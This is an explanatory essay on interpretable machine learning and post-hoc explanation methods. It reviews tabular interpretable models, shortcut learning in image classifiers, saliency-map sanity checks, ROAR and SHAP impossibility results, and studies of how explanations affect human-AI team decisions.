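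*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a program that instead shows how much each input contributes to a prediction. It first fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new applicant, it finds the most similar past cases and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas, so the officer can see exactly how many points income or debt added. Over 386 classification evaluations, TICL³ trailed the newer TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points. It outperformed CatBoost, a widely used boosted ensemble, in 266 of them (69%).

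The new black boxes predict at most slightly better than their interpretable versions. TICL³ trails by about a point, and it beats a good boosted ensemble more often than not. Whether a bank should care about that gap depends on its tolerance, as before. But these versions are much less interpretable than a short rule list. KernelICL's user can see which past borrowers influenced a prediction but not why the transformer treated them as similar. With TICL³, the formula changes from one applicant to the next, and its coefficients don't show how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases. A defendant could check Rudin's three rules for bail without a computer. The small gaps between TabICL and its interpretable versions are not evidence of how well such a short rule list would predict by comparison.

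### Accuracy or expert time

Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, developers need time to find it. Crook and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between performance, explainability and time. With a fixed amount of time, they say, developers of some systems can gain explainability only by giving up performance, but they may be able to improve both if they have longer.

For the bank choosing among four candidate models, the delay can matter more than the final accuracy. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 decisions a month and already uses rule list D, which is wrong about 19% of applicants. Its analysts could replace D with black box A, which has an error rate of 14.0%, after one month, or with rule list C, at 14.6%, after four. Waiting for C means using D for three more months, which adds 150 mistakes. After that, C makes only six more mistakes a month than A would have, so it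 would take just over two years for the difference in accuracy to cause as many mistakes as the delay.

Rudin had anticipated part of this objection. She agreed that interpretable models can take a lot of computing and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. But she argued that for high-stakes decisions, the analysts' time costs less than a flawed or overcomplicated model. Crook and colleagues accept that high stakes justify the effort, but they want developers to ask how well the same experts could explain a black box if they spent the same number of hours on it.

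The FICO model hints at where expert time goes. The team used its knowledge of credit to sort the inputs into ten groups, so that a reader could see ten separate estimates of risk. This raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over the single-layer version, which has no groups. Preparing the inputs mattered more for accuracy, and an automatic procedure chose the cut-offs.

Billa and colleagues found an "interpretability tax" in training time, because methods that explicitly search for a sparse model take significantly longer to train. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, as is finding the least discriminatory algorithm. In practice, better algorithms have helped a great deal. Rudin reports that her group's method for building scorecards with whole-number points takes a few minutes with a moderate number of inputs. One medical collaborator had spent months trying to build such a scorecard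 by hand. By 2026, according to INFORMS, her group could list whole sets of nearly optimal trees and let users filter them by fairness or monotonicity. Longer training matters little to a bank that retrains once a year, and these tools may save analysts more time than they add in computing.

Rudin also proposed making the companies that sell black boxes responsible for searching for interpretable models. Under her stricter proposal, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model existed. Under the milder one, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule would also produce evidence that the debate has lacked, although sellers have little incentive to try hard with methods that compete with their products.

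### Images and text

The case for interpretable models is weaker when the inputs are pixels or words. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin argues that interpretability has to mean something different in each field. For images, she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities, so the user sees the same comparisons the network used. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. In slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, she claims equal accuracy for interpretable deep learning in computer vision more generally. As with KernelICL, though, a deep network still computes the similarities, and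 a user can't check why it rates two throats as similar.

Accuracy scores on images can also be misleading. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. Such a network can do well on test images from the same hospitals and much worse on images from elsewhere. The pneumonia models of the 1990s might similarly have done much worse under a different treatment policy.

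Her most striking medical example began with a widely used black-box model that could predict breast cancer risk from mammograms years in advance, though doctors could not see why it made its predictions. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team discovered that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which nobody had previously recognised as a predictor. The team then built a much simpler model around this asymmetry that performed "nearly as well" and could show where the risk lay. Doctors gained a new clue about the disease, probably with a small loss of accuracy. As with Breiman's hepatitis patients, the black box had helped researchers find the simpler model.

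Crook and colleagues doubt that this can work everywhere. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language, and deep networks that learned their own features then performed far better. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, but they cannot describe how in terms of pixels or word fragments. Crook and colleagues conclude that some fields probably contain patterns too complex for simple models, and they cite large language models as a prominent example. Rudin had argued that an interpretable model might find any pattern that a black box can use. The evidence on bail and credit mostly supports her, but none of her examples is a short, readable model that can write coherent text, and attempts to build interpretable language models have had to start from large neural networks.

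## From 2018: explanations tested on the models they explain

When developers cannot find an accurate model that people can read, as often happens with images and text, they can use a black-box model and explain its outputs post hoc. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for such explanations, including revealing faulty reasoning and improving the model or its training data. An explanation that did either would raise performance, as the strong form of complementarity predicts.

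This suggests a way to test explanations. If an explanation gives true information about a model, using it should help someone predict the model's outputs, find its faults or improve it. If it doesn't help, the method may have produced a false explanation, the test may measure something other than how well the explanation fits the model, or people may have drawn a conclusion that a true explanation doesn't support. Martens and colleagues give an example of a false explanation, in which a lender cites stable employment although its credit model ignores it.

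In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) relied on this inference to argue that a method can help with debugging only if its output depends on what the model has learned. The reverse inference, from a good test result to a true explanation, is less safe because a false explanation can score well on a flawed test.

### A horse classifier that relied on a caption

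The best-known success involved two programs that recognised objects in photographs, a deep neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. Both programs were very accurate on test images of horses, cars and people.

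The team explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature attribution method. LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing it among the parts of the model that produced it, until every pixel has a score. The scores add up to the output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Colouring each pixel by its score gives a heat map, also called a saliency map. The neural network's heat map for a photograph of a horse highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a source tag credited the photograph's origin in small print. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was distinctive of horses. The problem did not show up in test accuracy because the test images came from the same collection and had the same tags.

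Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heat map by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse images, the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he could not see a face.

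Thousands of heat maps are too many to read by hand, so the team also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar ones. It found four groups among the horse images: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding scenery. It also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so its developers had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 object classes without spotting this.

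### Correcting the model

A developer who finds a shortcut can remove the cue from the training data and retrain the model, or disable the parts of the model that respond to the cue. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, corrected models that learn without task labels. Other developers build on such models, so one shortcut can spread to many applications.

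One of these models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and accompanying text from the internet. The team used CLIP's internal description of each image to classify eight kinds of truck, and explained why CLIP treated pairs of images as similar. In one pair, both showing garbage trucks, much of the similarity came from a printed logo in the corner. The team then removed the signals in an early layer that responded most to text.

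The team also tested D2Neighbors, which inspects factory products by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of defect-free products. The explanation showed that part of its score came from fine-grained noise in the background. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed the noise away, D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. The team corrected this by blurring every image slightly before scoring it. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, had a milder form of the same weakness.

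| Model | Change in the data | Before correction: usual data | Before correction: changed data | After correction: usual data | After correction: changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks (accuracy) | Logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

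In all three cases the correction recovered the lost performance without reducing performance on the usual data. This is the strong form of complementarity, and the developers learned what to change from the explanation. However, the researchers chose the changed conditions after seeing the explanations, so they tested the same weakness they had corrected. Photographs from other factories would have been a harder test. A correction can also lower the score on the original test set. If the horse classifier could no longer use the tag, it would probably recognise fewer horses in PASCAL VOC, just as a doctor's edits to the pneumonia model would probably have lowered its AUC.

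Developers can sometimes reduce shortcuts more simply. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that each detector it examined used a different kind of shortcut, and reduced these shortcuts by combining the detectors.

A breakdown of errors can also reveal a fault without any explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on a medical version of CLIP, using chest X-rays from two sources. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, with equal weight on each class. It classified every test image from one source correctly, but gave false alarms on 40% of the COVID-free images from the other, or 10 out of 25. Comparing the two sources would have revealed this, but only to someone who knew which source each image came from. The explanation did not require this information. It also showed that the model treated COVID-19 images as similar because they had similar text printed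 on them, which probably caused the fault.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

LRP gave the two horse classifiers different heat maps for the same photograph. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had tested whether other popular methods also depend on the model. The simplest method they tested is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the model's weights do. Guided backprop calculates something similar but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture.

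In the first test, the team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input. They compared the new heat map with the original at each stage, of which there were 17 for Inception v3, an image-recognition network. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so its heat maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

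Gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions instead of single pixels, passed both tests. Guided backprop and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their heat maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. A guided backprop map of a bird still showed a bird, although the network could no longer recognise one. The team pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model, produces strikingly similar pictures. People who see a neatly outlined bird may find the explanation convincing for reasons unrelated to the network.

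For some methods, the result depended on how the team measured similarity. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Its maps still resembled the originals after many layers had become random if the team ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately if they included the signs. The resemblance persisted because the multiplication gives a black pixel, whose value is 0, a score of 0 whatever the gradient. The shape of a white digit on a black background therefore shows through even if the gradients are pure noise.

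The result also depends on the network's architecture and on the task. The team acknowledged that an untrained image network already responds to edges and shapes, so a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that in a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network and a trained one could have similar maps without any fault in the method.

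They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The guided backprop maps of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those of the random network highlighted both objects. On these tasks guided backprop did as well as plain gradients.

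Yona and Greenfeld still held that nobody should debug a model with a method that doesn't depend on it, but they concluded that the test is too weak to rank the many methods that pass. Their result shows that guided backprop sometimes depends on the model. The method is still not useful on ordinary photographs of one object, because its map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

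### Removing the most important pixels

A map can depend on the model and still rank the pixels badly. An obvious way to check the ranking is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how far accuracy falls, but the network was not trained on photographs with missing pixels, and this alone can ruin its predictions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

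They built this retraining into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding pixels that matter. The table shows the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

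| Method of ranking pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backprop | 70.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Random choice | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three widely used methods did worse than picking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add random noise to 15 copies of the image and calculate the gradients for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Results were similar on collections of bird and food photographs.

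One objection to ROAR is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose a network identifies a bird by its left wing and the map correctly highlights that wing. After ROAR removes it, the new network can learn to use the right wing, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues accepted that the model is different and that duplicated information can hide the effect of a removal. But they argued that if accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

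In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed that even a large fall in accuracy can mislead. Their example uses images of two pixels, each made black or white by the toss of a fair coin. The correct label is the colour of the first pixel. Half of the models rely on the first pixel and half rely, mistakenly, on the second. A truthful map gives the higher score to the pixel that the model uses, while a fixed map always gives it to the first pixel. ROAR removes the higher-scoring pixel and trains a new model on what is left.

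| Pixel the model relies on | Accuracy after retraining, truthful map | Accuracy after retraining, fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 50% |

If the model relies on the second pixel, the truthful map leads ROAR to remove it. The first pixel remains, and the new model gets every label right. The fixed map contains no information about the model, but it gets the better score because it always leads ROAR to remove the pixel that determines the label. ROAR therefore measures how well a map finds what is informative in the data, which may not be what the model uses.

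In real photographs, the shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network was 71.0% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28.2% accurate when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depended on a model. They then blurred the maps of real attribution methods, which makes the highest-scoring pixels clump together. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

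This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they removed.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found signs of this. In its ROAR test on small photographs, removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, guided backprop or a version of SHAP did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM and three other methods did find important pixels. One of those three scored slightly below GradCAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap.

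The holes can also distort the score in the opposite direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network extra clues. If a map marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network may recognise the bird from that shape.

### Cues that nobody suspects

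People often use heat maps to look for unknown shortcuts in a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works by planting shortcuts. In one experiment, networks estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. The team pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class that had carried the cue in training, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

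They compared heat maps using a similarity score. A score of 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar, and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. The table shows the results for the hospital tag. In the two middle columns, a score of 1 would mean that the map highlighted the tag and nothing else.

| Method | Tagged images, flawed model: match with the tag | Tagged images, sound model: match with the tag | Untagged images: similarity of the two models' maps |
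|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. A user who suspected the tag and examined tagged images would have seen it highlighted in the flawed model's maps, but also, somewhat less, in the maps of sound models. When the team repeated the experiment with photographs of dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71).

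A user with only untagged images would have been worse off. Guided backprop gave nearly the same maps for both models. The other methods' maps differed, but in practice the user has no sound model to compare against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. The team's study of 200 users also gave discouraging results.

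The discovery of the horse tag, which nobody had suspected either, is consistent with these results because the tag was visible and appeared in a fifth of the horse images. Anyone who examined enough heat maps would come across it. The hardest condition in the 2022 experiment rules this out by withholding every image with the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues also guarded against false alarms by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere. A sound model would have given the same answer with and without the tag, even if its heat map happened to highlight it.

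*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and this measure can compare all types of explanation. It concludes that some post-hoc methods may be effective.

### Why SHAP can do no better than guessing

Experiments can only show that a method fails on particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores φⱼ of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of reference cases.

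Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The second is linearity. If the model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

With a single input there is only one score, so completeness alone determines it. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and the baseline is four past applicants who earned 20, 30, 50 and 60 thousand. A new applicant earns 40 thousand. The table shows the chance of approval under three models.

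| Model | Income 20 | Income 30 | Income 40 (applicant) | Income 50 | Income 60 | Baseline average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% | +10 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% | +10 |
| C | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% | +10 |

Income gets a score of +10 points under all three models, but a rise in income from 40 to 50 would raise the applicant's chance of approval by ten points under model A, lower it by ten under model B and leave it unchanged under model C. An applicant therefore can't infer from the score whether earning more would help. The score can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If model A approved 90% of people who earn 60, the baseline average would be 60% and the score would be zero, although a rise from 40 to 50 would still add ten points to the chance of approval.

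The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and any rule for interpreting the scores. Suppose a user wants to distinguish models in which more income helps from those in which it hurts. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of correctly classifying each model in which more income helps, it has at most a 20% chance of correctly classifying some models in which more income hurts. Guessing "helps" at random 80% of the time would do just as well. The proof requires that the model could be any of a wide range of nonlinear functions, which is true of neural networks. It does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear.

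This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, they proved that the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but the team changed one pixel at a time, and users seldom want to know the effect of a single pixel.

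The scores in the bank example are true, and the applicant's chance of approval is ten points above the baseline average. But it is a mistake to use the scores to predict what would happen if the applicant's income changed. The bank can find that out by entering an income of 50 and reading the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries of this kind and calculate how many a user needs. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, δ the range over which the user varies the input, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. After n random queries, the chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to one input is:

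1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together. For a ten-pixel watermark, the team estimates that reaching a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

### Repairs up to 2026

Some of these flaws now have remedies. Designers can run the randomisation tests before they release a method, and some methods pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier built to show which patches of a picture it uses. When its developers randomised the weights layer by layer, the heat maps changed greatly, so HiT does not share guided backprop's failure. Passing the test is still a weak requirement, as Yona and Greenfeld said.

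Researchers have also made progress on cues that are hard to spot in an ordinary heat map. The attribution methods in the 2022 experiment could not reliably reveal the blurred background, although the blur covered a definite area that a correct map would have highlighted. Kauffmann and colleagues found another such cue, the noise in factory photographs, by dividing the scores among coarse and fine levels of detail as well as among pixels. This does not solve the problem of unknown cues in general, because someone still has to think of looking at levels of detail.

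The removal test has been only partly fixed. Retraining dealt with the problem that the holes were unfamiliar to the model, and other researchers designed a variant called ROAD to stop the shape of the holes from revealing the label. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues report that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than for ROAR. They advise against ranking methods by the score alone and suggest reporting how smooth each method's maps are, but they don't want researchers to abandon either test. They also warn that a biased test could mislead researchers who use attribution to study the inside of language models, for instance to check the features that sparse autoencoders find.

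Explanations can still vary when the model and data stay the same. SHAP is usually too slow to calculate exactly, so programs estimate it from random samples. Martens and colleagues describe a credit model for which two SHAP runs with different random seeds produce different sets of important inputs. More samples would reduce this variation but would not avoid the impossibility theorem, which also applies to exact scores. A developer can escape the theorem only by giving up completeness or linearity, restricting the kind of model, or querying the model directly. Faster methods of probing a model exist, but according to Bilodeau and colleagues, nobody has established which tasks they are guaranteed to work for.

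## From 2019: explanations tested on the decisions people make

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. When a loan officer, judge or doctor makes the final decision, the model only gives advice. Researchers therefore began to test the person and the model as a team, measuring how accurate the person's decisions are with that advice. A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions.

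Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applicants correctly without AI and has 1,000 applications, 200 of them from self-employed people. Model X is wrong about 10% of applicants in every group, or 100 in all. Model Y is wrong about half of the self-employed applicants and 5% of the others, or 140 in all. The officer cannot tell which of X's answers are wrong, so the best option is to accept them all, which makes the decisions 90% accurate. With Y, the officer learns to ignore the advice on self-employed applicants and judges them unaided, making 40 mistakes. Accepting Y's advice on everyone else adds another 40, so the decisions are 92% accurate.

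Together, the officer and Y decide better (92%) than either does alone (80% and 86%), which is a team gain. The officer and X together do only as well as X alone. Researchers often call a team gain "complementary performance" or "synergy". It differs from complementarity between goals, but the two are connected because, if explaining a model's advice led to better decisions, interpretability would have improved performance.

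*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that predictable performance can be worth a slight loss of accuracy. It trained models to maximise the expected results of a team in which a person either accepts the model's advice or solves the task alone. On several high-stakes datasets, this gave better expected results than training for accuracy. But the calculations relied on assumptions about how skilled the person was and how serious mistakes would be, so the result needed testing on real people.

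When a decision has only two possible answers, the team's accuracy depends on three numbers:

team accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the AI's own accuracy, s is the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and c is the share of its wrong advice that the person overrules. If the AI is 90% accurate and the person rejects 5% of its correct advice, the team loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. The person must then catch 45% of the AI's mistakes to get back to 90%. A good explanation would raise both s and c, but one that only makes the advice more convincing raises s and lowers c.

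### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the first experiment, everyone with a model saw the same New York apartments, the same eight facts about each and essentially the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients.

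The two-input version with visible coefficients is about as interpretable as a model can be. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following them would have helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the average errors in this research as $331,000 for people alone, $200,000 for the model alone and $232,000 for people with the model.

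The researchers also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model overprices because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. For one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's price less than people who could not. The second experiment, which cut all prices to a tenth to match typical American homes, gave the same result.

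In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they heard about any model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, visible coefficients again led to worse corrections, but the difference essentially disappeared among people who were warned that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people had also just worked out the model's price themselves and may have stayed close to it.

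The harm therefore depended on how and when people saw the model's workings. Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice. A transparent model may help a developer looking for faults even if it does not help a user estimating twelve prices. All four experiments used lay people and one kind of model, so an experienced valuer might have reacted differently.

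### Advice accepted whether right or wrong

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the human-AI team. In a test on fake reviews, for example, people alone were 51.1% accurate, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them copy it more often looks helpful.

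They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. LIME highlighted the words in each review that had most influenced the AI, and a researcher wrote short arguments for the logic questions. A bonus for high accuracy discouraged participants from just copying the AI.

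All the teams achieved a team gain, but the explanations did not significantly increase it. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. In the formula, s rose and c fell, and the effects roughly cancelled out.

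The book reviews were an exception, since people shown an explanation did about five points better even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them cautious.

The team also tried explaining the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer. On the reviews, replacing LIME's highlights with passages a researcher had chosen made no significant difference either.

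Language models can now write fluent arguments for any answer, which may make this problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 24 of 80 people (30%) outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations designed to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the earlier pattern.

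### Measuring both sides of the trade-off

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured performance and explainability, which DARPA's chart had plotted without data, for two public programmes. One predicts which Portuguese pupils will fail, so that a school can offer extra tutoring to up to a quarter of its pupils. The other predicts which houses in King County, Washington, are worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can choose up to a quarter of houses to inspect.

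They ran one study for each programme, with 168 people who worked in education or in real estate. Each participant saw one black box, with or without SHAP scores, and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. For each model, the participant had to predict how it would classify a particular pupil or house and name the input that had the most influence on its classifications overall.

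People were not significantly better with the interpretable models at predicting the output (p = 0.296 in both studies) or naming the main input (p = 0.087 and 0.108). They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. With a decision tree, many named the input at the top of the diagram even when the instructions indicated that another mattered more. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one input, 24 another and 20 a third, whereas 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula agreed on one input.

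However, everyone, even those given a black box, saw a list of the model's inputs, coloured by how much each mattered overall. The studies therefore show that people did about as well with this summary, sometimes with SHAP scores added, as with the summary plus a tree or a formula. The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not prove that the models were equally easy to understand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that naming the most important input is only a stand-in for making a good decision.

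The table compares the best black box with the best interpretable model on each measure. Precision covers only the quarter of pupils or houses that each model ranked highest.

| Programme | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Pupils | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

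Bell and colleagues found that both accuracy gaps were less than one percentage point. The only sizeable gap was seven percentage points in precision on housing, or 70 more worthwhile visits for every 1,000 houses flagged. That difference would matter to an assessor with limited staff, but it doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

But XGBoost alone accounts for this gap. The random forest's precision was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. Participants saw the random forest as the black box, so the study did not test how well people understood XGBoost, the model with the seven-point lead. XGBoost also found only slightly more of the expensive houses in its top quarter, with a recall of 77% against 74% for the best interpretable model. The data therefore do not show the steady trade-off between performance and explainability that DARPA drew, and they leave open whether the most precise model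 was as easy to understand as the others.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The most favourable results come from experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the image areas that led to the score.

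Balanced accuracy, the measure in the first row of the table, is the average of the share of defects or lesions found and the share of sound products or clear X-rays passed.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Factory, AI alone | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map | Radiology, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
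| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | n/a | 72.4% | 82.1% | n/a |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | n/a | 57.7% | 50.8% | n/a |

In the factory, the heat maps helped workers follow more of the correct advice and overrule more of the wrong advice, without taking longer. Their median error rate fell to about a fifth.

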